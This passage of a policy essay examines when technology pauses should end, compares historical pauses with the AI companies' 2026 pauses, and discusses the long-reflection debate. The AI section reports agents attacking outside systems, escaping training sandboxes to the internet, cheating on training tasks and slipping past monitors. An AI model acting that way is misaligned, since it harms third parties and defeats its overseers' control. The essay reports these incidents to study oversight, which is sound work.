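Expiry helps in the first row, where the institution would otherwise refuse many good technologies. It makes outcomes worse in the second row, which could describe a legislature where makers of harmful products can end a delay just by blocking a vote on renewal. If deadlock is equally likely for good and harmful technologies, expiry helps when the technology looks worth launching on present evidence and makes outcomes worse when it doesn't. If the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, expiry is better unless deadlock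 is more than twice as likely for a harmful technology as for a good one.

This helps explain why people disagree about how long an AI pause should last. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues for a long one because researchers know little about how to make AI that is smarter than humans reliable or safe. Someone who believes this should fear a launch that happens by default more than a ban that lasts too long. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. An open-ended treaty fits their view of the risk, but a later launch would then depend on their successors, who may never agree to it.

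### Evidence and criteria

A rule that officials may renew a delay only on stated evidence, such as a failed safety test, stops them from postponing a launch out of habit. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to extend the delay, so the delay ends if a harmful system passes every available test. The opposite rule, under which the delay continues until developers prove safety, could make the delay permanent for the reason Barnett gives.

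*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a global halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development won't cause a catastrophe, and warns that progress towards this may be slow or unpredictable. This standard doesn't require strict proof, but officials would have to decide how much confidence is enough. *Pause For Thought* describes a similar pause, lasting until society has completed its social and political preparations, but opponents of a launch could always find something left to prepare.

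Fixing the criteria in advance would help the officials who kept postponing. A year before a launch, the disruption and the benefits both lie in the future, so these officials give them the same half weight and prefer launching next year to launching the year after. They could commit to the criteria at that point, before the disruption is close enough to deter them. But a commitment firm enough to overcome their reluctance may also prevent them from responding sensibly to bad news. Bostrom expects much of the essential context to become clear only as events unfold, which is a reason to let officials depart from the criteria when they can point to a specific new danger.

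The delay can also end gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would permit low-risk uses from the start, such as specialised AI for medicine, and allow more as understanding improves. It also raises the question of what conditions would let a highly secure, monitored project continue during the halt. *Pause For Thought* summarises Manheim's proposal for an agency that would quickly approve small systems and minor new uses of existing ones while closely watching the most advanced systems. Allowing uses gradually reduces what people lose by waiting and lets them learn from use, but it also gives developers more chances to describe a dangerous system as a minor change.

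### Limits on inputs and the ability to halt

A limit on chips reduces overhang only while governments enforce it. If they lift it as soon as a pause ends, companies can combine the chips they have with several years of better methods. It would be safer to keep a cap on the computing power used to train each system and raise it in steps. Governments would then need their powers for longer than the pause, so protecting against overhang increases the risk from enforcement. Limiting methods would be even more intrusive, because governments would have to restrict what researchers study and publish.

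To make abuse harder, Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that operate only with the permission of several independent parties and reveal only the information needed for each decision. A halt could also require several parties' permission. Suppose three bodies must all agree, and each independently approves 90 percent of justified halts and 20 percent of unjustified ones. Together they would approve fewer than 1 percent of unjustified halts, but they would also reject about 27 percent of justified ones, allowing those dangerous launches to go ahead.

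Governments can also prepare to halt development before asking anyone to stop. They could keep a register of large computing centres, train inspectors and pass the necessary laws. *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* compares this to installing a sprinkler system if nobody can fight the fire today. Preparing this way uses up less public patience than an early pause and leaves current products on sale. However, it also makes a mistaken halt easier to order, and a government could be tempted to use the new powers for other purposes.

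A prepared halt needs a trigger, such as a particular test result. *Pause For Thought* mentions promises by some leading laboratories to slow down when the time is right, and describes them as believable to varying degrees. An agreed trigger would leave less to the laboratories' judgement, but someone still has to decide how sensitive it should be. Suppose a good technology is worth 100, a harmful one −200 and a halt 0. A sensitive trigger stops 80 percent of harmful technologies and 35 percent of good ones, while a less sensitive trigger stops 60 percent and 5 percent. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the expected value is 44 with the sensitive trigger, 60 with the less sensitive one and 40 with no trigger. With a 50 percent chance of harm, the sensitive trigger is better, at 12.5 against 7.5. These figures assume that a halt is permanent. If officials can reverse a mistaken halt, a sensitive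 trigger loses less, so the trigger's sensitivity and the rule for ending the halt have to be set together.

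## What institutions did with past pauses

Nobody has measured how often institutions misuse a delay. The closest evidence is what they did during past pauses in work on risky technologies. Five episodes are useful here, ranging from 1950s physics to AI companies in 2026. In each, some people stopped work to find something out while others carried on.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.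 They wanted the delay to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it. Few laboratories could do the work, scientists at some of the leading ones had signed the letter, and most laboratories depended on public money. Other research continued, including experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The letter asked only that researchers think carefully before doing those experiments.

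About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA experiments. They had hardly any new data on how dangerous the experiments were, so they spent four days working out how to proceed despite the uncertainty. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment would have to be. Besides physical barriers, they proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, an idea strongly promoted by the biologist Sydney Brenner. They agreed to let most experiments go ahead with containment and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the scheme into binding guidelines for its grant-holders.

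Most of the evidence about the danger came after the pause. In one study published in 1979, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious to mice in that form than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Asilomar worked rather like the partial release described earlier, because the pause gave scientists time to agree on limits and they then learned from limited use.

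The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), criticises scientists for defining the problem as one of laboratory safety, which kept the decision largely in their own hands. But in July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local residents studied them. The panel had no experts in the field, but within about six months it had heard both sides and recommended letting the experiments go ahead with some extra precautions, which the council adopted.

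### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, partly because of public alarm about radioactive fallout. They hoped to learn whether they could verify a permanent ban. That summer, experts from both sides had met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could probably detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year, and for longer if the talks made progress. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November before stopping.

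New knowledge soon made a treaty harder to reach. Data from American underground tests in October 1958 showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959, American physicists calculated that a state could greatly muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. The American government began a research programme on detection in response, but the Soviets suspected that the new findings were an excuse to demand more inspections.

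At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer bound by the moratorium on nuclear tests, though he promised to give notice before resuming them. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At Los Alamos, American scientists secretly carried out several dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, on the view that these did not count as weapons tests.

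The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on September 1 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet one. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had been preparing for many months. He rejected another informal moratorium, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists ready for a test that might never happen. A pause therefore favored a state that could prepare in secret and order people to stay at their posts. This is a different kind of overhang from the stockpile of chips described earlier.

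The pause in nuclear testing collapsed even though few states took part and a large test in the atmosphere was hard to hide. The Soviet Union had no need to cheat, because it could simply announce that it was leaving. What states had learned about detection had little influence on the decision to resume testing, but it did shape their next agreement. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions fairly well. They left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to inspect.

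### European approvals of genetically modified crops, 1998–2004

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops without any of its institutions formally adopting a halt. The last approvals under the old rules came in October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until there were rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to do so, because an approval needed a large majority. The European Commission could have acted when governments deadlocked, but for years it chose not to.

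Farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada continued to plant the crops, and Europe kept importing varieties it had already approved. Researchers also kept working. In 2001, the Commission published a review of 81 projects it had funded over 15 years. The projects had found no new risks to health or the environment beyond the usual uncertainties of plant breeding.

Britain made the most direct use of a delay to learn something. The government and the industry agreed to hold back commercial planting while scientists compared genetically modified and conventional crops side by side on farms across the country. Results for three of the crops appeared in 2003. Fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, while fields of modified maize had more. The difference came from the weedkillers that farmers used with each crop. In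 March 2004, the government opposed growing the beet and rape as tested but accepted the maize with conditions. A few weeks later, the company that owned the maize gave up on selling it and blamed the conditions.

By then the European Union had the rules that the five governments had asked for and a new food safety authority. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a type of sweetcorn for import after governments had again failed to agree. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay". The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

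The European Union's halt on approving genetically modified crops produced new rules and a body to assess the evidence, but governments were as divided after it as before. They still rarely assembled a large enough majority to approve or reject a crop, so the Commission approved imports by default, and Europe accepted almost no new varieties for planting. A 2015 law let each country refuse to grow them, and more than half did. Safety studies could not settle the dispute because much of it was about what kind of farming people wanted and whom they trusted.

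### Influenza research, 2012–2013, and the American funding pause, 2014–2017

In 2011, two research groups reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals through the air. They said the work would help people prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared that an accident or an attack could start one. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. In their letter, they said the pause would allow time to explain the benefits of the research and discuss how to reduce its risks, but they didn't raise the question of whether the experiments should happen at all.

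The pause lasted a year. During that time, the World Health Organization issued safety guidance for laboratories, the American government wrote new rules for dangerous research, and both research groups published their results in full. Other work on the virus continued. In January 2013, the researchers said the pause had served its purpose in many countries. They asked colleagues not to restart in countries, including the United States, where the government had not yet decided on the conditions.

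In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more infectious in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause first affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause could not stop researchers who had other funding, and it did not apply abroad.

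This time the government asked more broadly whether the benefits justified the risks. It paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an assessment of more than a thousand pages. The assessors could compare the risks of different experiments, but they had poor data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so they could not say with confidence how likely an accident was. The government's advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight.

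The three-year pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals individually before funding them. The new procedure followed the board's main conclusion, but the data on accidents were still missing, and the question the government had asked remained unsettled. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not defined clearly enough which projects needed review. In May 2025, a presidential order again halted federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

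### The AI companies in 2026

The AI pauses were much shorter, and companies imposed them on themselves. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research computing clusters, then restored these activities one by one under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while smaller ones continued.

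OpenAI had begun to worry about Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without help. Its safety rules required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

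OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems more thoroughly from the internet and to monitor more of what its models did. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It restarted the largest run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, concluded that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks but was safe enough to release with restrictions. In a test modelled on the July incident, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did.

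OpenAI's decision to resume drew on what the company had learned, but it had not learned enough. Twenty-three days after the largest run restarted, on September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet through a gap in the network controls. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. That argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

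OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more tests in which AI agents tried to break out. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause with other incidents from the summer and reports that OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

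The September pause ended on October 1. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI put its length at 11 days. That count starts from the incident. The wider halt began later, and the company announced it only on September 25. In the tests, agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting and concluded that agents had no easy way out that its monitoring would miss.

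The evidence for these conclusions comes from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the company's account of the restart, which appeared three weeks after training resumed, and mentions no outside check of it. Earlier in the year, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

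OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause ended. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not explain what those improvements would be. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that each model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release. The company's own advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

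Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In April, before any of the summer's incidents, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It found that more than 10 percent had problems, such as being impossible for a model to complete without cheating, and it put those tasks back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 engineers to security and related work and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers in this effort sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that the security work had largely overlooked safety tests, especially those run by outside companies.

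That omission mattered in July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real computer systems during such tests. The company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. Most of the paused work had resumed by August 31, though some tasks stayed on hold until staff could review them or the software improved. In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Dey judged this response narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

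To investigate the cause, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Models with ordinary training did not behave as badly. The result supported Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training tasks had contributed to the incidents, but did not prove it. The company later conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for it.

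In November, Anthropic announced its first delay to a whole generation of models. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to improve security and move over 100 more employees to safety work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a release delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) describes them as a training delay, and reports a separate pause on releasing new models until Anthropic can better detect misuse. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) also ties the six weeks to training, and reports that no incident prompted the decision.

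Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects will continue and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it judges its own progress by January unsatisfactory.

### Which features went with useful learning

| Pause | Length | Who could end it | What people learned | Did the decision use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Scientists and their funders | How to contain the experiments | Yes |
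| Nuclear tests | 34 months | Any of the three states | Underground tests were hard to verify | Not in 1961, but the 1963 treaty did |
| European crop approvals | 5 years 7 months | The Commission, or a large majority of governments | Little new danger to health, some effects on wildlife | In Britain; hardly at all in European votes |
| H5N1 experiments | 12 months (planned: 60 days) | Researchers and their funders | Mostly how to set safety rules | Yes, for the rules |
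| American funding pause | 38 months | The US government | Which experiments needed review, but not how likely accidents were | Partly |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Weaknesses in isolation and monitoring | Yes, but it missed a gap |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | More flaws in software and settings | Yes, by its own account |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Anthropic | Too few protections around tests | Yes, though some tasks stayed on hold |

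During past pauses, scientists could answer narrow questions, such as how to contain a bacterium, whether a crop left fewer weeds, or whether an agent could escape from a particular computer system. The American funding pause and the European halt dealt with much broader disputes over risks, benefits and values, and mostly produced procedures. But narrow questions can miss the main danger. Anthropic spent the spring fixing its training tasks and its own security, but the trouble came from tests run elsewhere.

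Having a body able to decide also made a clear difference. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, so the Asilomar scheme became a working rule within 16 months. In Europe, the evidence went to governments that could neither approve nor reject, and the Commission was reluctant to decide in their place. The AI companies could decide within days because the same managers ordered the pause, set the conditions and judged whether they had met them. This arrangement is a disadvantage when the managers also profit from resuming.

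Whether a pause held depended more on how much each participant could gain by leaving than on how few participants there were. Having few participants made the recombinant DNA pause easy to observe, but the nuclear test moratorium collapsed with only three states taking part. A biologist who ignored the 1974 letter calling for the DNA pause risked a scandal for the sake of one experiment, while the Soviet Union gained a large lead in preparation when it left the test moratorium in 1961.

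The record on deadlines is mixed too. The 60-day influenza pause lasted six times as long as planned, and Eisenhower's one-year suspension gradually became an informal, non-binding arrangement. The American funding pause had no end date and lasted more than three years. Asilomar had an effective deadline, but it was the date of a meeting at which people had to agree on something. OpenAI's September pause, the shortest of all, ended when the company judged that it had met its conditions. These cases support setting a date for a decision more than setting a date for a pause to expire.

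In several cases, people learned most about the technology by using it under limits. NIH tested modified bacteria in secure laboratories, British scientists grew the crops on real farms, and OpenAI set its agents to attack its own defences. The Gryphon assessors had to rely on existing records and lacked the most important numbers. Even in the nuclear case, the discovery that changed the negotiations came from explosions just before the moratorium.

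The institutions also failed in opposite directions. The European governments and, for some years, the American funding agencies failed by continuing to refuse. The nuclear powers failed by resuming, and the AI companies, if they err, seem likely to do so by resuming too soon. In the worked illustration, a tendency to launch mattered little when the technology was probably good, and much more when harm was as likely as not. A company that pauses itself is therefore a tolerable judge of when to resume if the technology is probably safe, but a poor one if it may well be harmful.

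### How far the comparison can be trusted

Five episodes are too few to establish much. Even if three independent, randomly chosen pauses with the same feature had all gone well, the true success rate of such pauses could still be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The features also tend to occur together. The recombinant DNA pause had a narrow question, few participants, a fixed meeting and a strong funder, so nobody can tell which of these made it work.

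The cases are not a random sample. Historians write about pauses that were dramatic or successful, while a laboratory that quietly puts off an experiment leaves little trace. People also forget proposed pauses that nobody adopted. For 2026, most of the information comes from the companies, which chose what to publish and when.

Nobody could observe what would have happened without the pause, so the closest comparison is the United States, where farmers planted genetically modified crops throughout the European halt. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating conventional food, but reported that weeds resistant to the weedkillers used with them had become a serious problem for farmers. Europe avoided some of this problem but also missed some of the benefits. It also learned from American farmers'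 experience without taking the same risk, which would have been impossible if the whole world had paused.

These cases also provide little evidence about false launches. The organisms that worried scientists in 1974 turned out to be far safer than many had feared, so an institution that approved everything would have looked just as wise as NIH. Testing whether institutions can recognise a harmful technology would require cases where the technology was harmful and the harm was hard to see.

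Much less money was at stake in most of the earlier pauses. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, a year after Asilomar, and the first drug from the technology reached patients in 1982. When Anthropic announced its delay, it had been publicly traded for 11 days and was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Of the earlier cases, only the nuclear moratorium involved rivals with so much to lose by falling behind.

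## Whether more time or reformed institutions would bring better judgement

None of the past pauses lasted six years, so nobody can tell from them what generations of further thought would do for people's judgement. Those who favour much longer delays expect them to lead to wiser decisions, for one of three reasons. Judgement may improve with time alone, only if someone reforms the institutions that decide, or only if people themselves change or acquire much better tools for thinking. If time is enough, people need only protect a long delay from interruption. If institutions have to change, a delay without reform is wasted, and if people have to change, the delay may have to last a generation or more.

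Whether time or reform improves judgement, the improvement has to be fast enough to justify the wait. Suppose each further period of waiting in the worked illustration loses another 10. If an institution refuses everything when it fails to use the evidence correctly, another period is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of correct use by at least 12.5 percentage points. If it launches everything when it fails, the rise has to be at least 25 points.

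### The long reflection

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes a strategy for humanity in three phases. People first reach *existential security*, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. They then hold a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve humanity's full potential. They needn't answer every moral question during the reflection, but they should be reasonably sure of their broad direction before each step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

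Security comes first because background risk accumulates throughout the reflection. Even a risk of 1 percent per century adds up to about 63 percent over 10,000 years. *What is existential security?*, a summary of this part of the book, repeats Ord's example of a safer path, in which the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each century. Humanity would then have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Ord thinks reducing risk this way may be easier than it sounds, because a good institution for managing risks would protect the present century and many later ones.

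William MacAskill described the long reflection in 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. If civilization lasts a billion years, that is the same fraction of its lifespan as seven hours of an 80-year life. To prepare for the debate, MacAskill would make changes that seem good on almost any moral view, such as increasing people's intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. If people never agreed, they could compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different values.

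### Irreversible choices on the way to security

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects that people could reach security only by making choices that the reflection should consider first. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power, and either could be permanent. MacAskill thinks the people who reflect may have enhanced their minds, but whether to alter human nature is one of the questions they would have to answer. Stocker adds that some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for the sake of distant descendants. Rulers might have to force them to, or extend human lives so that people could see the end of the process, and the reflection should consider both of these choices first too.

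Some philosophical questions need answers before humanity is secure from existential catastrophe. A review of *The Precipice* points out that people need to know how to estimate unprecedented risks before they can decide which ones to reduce. Depending on how sceptical they should be, they might put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 1,000 instead of Ord's 1 in 6.

This circularity defeats the proposal only if every route to security rules out important options. Ord hopes to reach security with very few binding international rules, just enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such rules would rule out far fewer options than a world state would, but they may not be enough if a dangerous technology becomes cheap.

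The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, arguing that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices point the same way, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive powers than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such powers would deserve the name "world government". People would also grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and it might last forever if any small group could veto ending it.

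Ord answered Hanson in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He called Hanson's target a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could take such a step once they had found a safer version or were sure that its risk was low or unavoidable.

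Ord's answer addresses the charge that a reflection would freeze society, but not the gradual changes Hanson describes. In the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter suggested permitting even very costly changes if people could in principle reverse them. Another replied that if the cost may be large enough, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible, so the rule would forbid very little. A third doubted that any society would pay for research on Alzheimer's disease yet forbid people to live beyond 120 for thousands of years. This commenter thought long delays were possible only for technologies that are very expensive to develop and offer individuals no clear benefit. Advanced AI is expensive to develop, but many individuals expect large benefits from it.

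Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions. His argument is therefore strong against a static civilization but weak against pausing a single technology for a few years.

### Flaws that more time may not correct

Dai's own proposal starts from the worry that "long reflection" makes it sound as if people have merely lacked time to think. Dai believes that humans are too flawed to build very powerful technologies, or to oversee them, and lists eight flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI or greater intelligence:

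- they have no workable moral framework, since every major theory has serious problems;
- they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy;
- they don't realise how bad they are at these things;
- they treat morality as a contest for status, in which careful thought usually counts against a person;
- they want power and rank, but rarely discuss this when planning for the future;
- they are easy to manipulate, for example with flattery or plausible arguments;
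- they don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it;
- they underestimate how flawed they are, and so put too much faith in partial solutions.

More time doesn't obviously help with flaws in judgement. A person who can't recognise a bad argument may spend another decade elaborating it, and a group that rewards confident talk will probably go on rewarding it. Dai therefore proposes a "long self-correction", a slow attempt to repair these flaws, which might not succeed.

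Dai also gives a reason why a short delay might achieve little. Suppose people have a 50 percent chance of having solved any one problem at the start, and each decade halves the remaining chance of failure, so the chance of success is 75 percent after ten years. For a single problem, the first decade adds the most. But if people must solve eight independent problems, their chance of having solved them all is 0.4 percent at the start, 10 percent after ten years, 34 percent after twenty and 60 percent after thirty. The second and third decades each add about 25 points, while the first adds fewer than 10. This result depends on the problems being independent, and Dai describes human flaws as interlocking. If solving one makes the others much easier, early progress could be worth more than the example suggests.

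Ord replied that he largely agreed and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He read Dai's list mainly as abilities people need to gain knowledge, so he thought it suggested how to carry out a long reflection. He would add scientific knowledge, such as what different routes could achieve and which steps would be irreversible. Both men want the process to happen before anyone builds superintelligence, and Ord would rely on narrower, safer tools such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. He would ideally allow thousands of years, and has calculated that people could take up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of the future.

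Ord would deal with the immediate dangers and build good defences before reflecting at length, but Dai doubts that people can be secure until they have corrected most of their flaws, because they might go wrong early on or stop too soon out of overconfidence. Ord expects traps like these to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification.

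Dai doesn't oppose reducing the immediate dangers, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as security. The rest is about whether people as they are now can be trusted to keep a long process on course.

Other commenters questioned the diagnosis. One thought that the real obstacle was coordination, because without it nobody could contain the risks or begin a self-correction, and suspected that societies have good reasons to reward action over philosophy. Another argued that people learn by trial and error, so they need only prevent mistakes too large or too fast to correct. That goal is much more modest than repairing human nature, and it would justify delaying only the technologies that could cause such mistakes.

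A third commenter asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected that the answer was "never". Dai's essay gives no test for this, so a delay for self-correction could become permanent even if the correction worked.

### Evidence from past moral progress

Dai is less pessimistic about time than the list of flaws suggests. His main hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over very long periods, and could continue if nobody gained the power to stop them. Ord (2020) also bases his optimism on past progress. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, he finds that persecution and intolerance have clearly declined over the centuries, while personal freedom and political equality have risen markedly. But he counts the treatment of billions of animals in the modern meat industry among the injustices that remain.

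MacAskill points out from the same record that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, and warns that people today are probably making equally bad mistakes without noticing them.

Past changes in values are weaker evidence of moral progress than they seem, because people judge the past by present standards. Even if values had drifted at random, people today would still see the changes as progress towards their own views. The abolition of slavery is harder to explain as random drift, because many campaigners gained nothing from it and some of their opponents relied on plainly false factual claims about enslaved people.

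The cause of the progress also matters. One commenter on Dai's essay credits technology, since machines and wealth made it easier to live without slaves, and modern media made it more rewarding to appear kind. The commenter sees the treatment of animals as a sign that people's motives have hardly changed. If technology did drive moral progress, delaying technology in general could also delay moral progress, though delaying one dangerous technology would have a much smaller effect.

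Even if the progress is real and continues, it may be too slow for most purposes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3,000 years of progress raised the chance of using evidence correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, or about 1.3 percentage points a century. In the illustration, where a good launch is worth 100, each century would then add about 1 to the value of a delay for an institution that would otherwise refuse everything. Relying on time alone would be worthwhile only if a century's delay lost less than 1. Only someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept so long a wait.

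There may also be no single answer for people to reach. Stocker doubts that all good values are compatible, and points to Athens and Sparta, which valued different kinds of freedom and could hardly have combined them. Another commenter on Dai's essay notes that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they learn things, so equally careful reflection could lead to different conclusions. MacAskill's compromise would help with this, but it requires the parties to keep their bargain for a very long time.

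### Competition while people wait

Values can also change without anyone reflecting on them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming.

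The same could happen to values during a long delay. If groups that care only about growth keep outcompeting groups that care about art, leisure or animals, the people who eventually decide whether to launch will mostly share the values of the growth-focused groups. Writers call this *value erosion* if it permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be. Assadi leaves open how bad such a future would be, since competition also helped produce much of what is good today.

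He observes that modern societies can sustain many practices that put them at a disadvantage, partly because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. This observation is especially awkward for a long reflection, because competition would have longer to eliminate such practices if technological change slowed or stopped.

Assadi gives three conditions, any of which might prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. States could coordinate closely enough to ban them without a world government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors, as some islanders could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

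He also derives a lower bound on the danger. If none of the conditions holds, and competition then inevitably decides the future, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each of the three probabilities is one half, the result is 12.5 percent. To get a result below 1 percent with three equal probabilities, a person would have to give each condition at least a 78 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones had failed. The formula assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. The result is a lower bound because a world government could stop harmful competition but might choose not to.

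Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. But they could see one another's boats, whereas states competing in secret research often cannot see what their rivals are doing.

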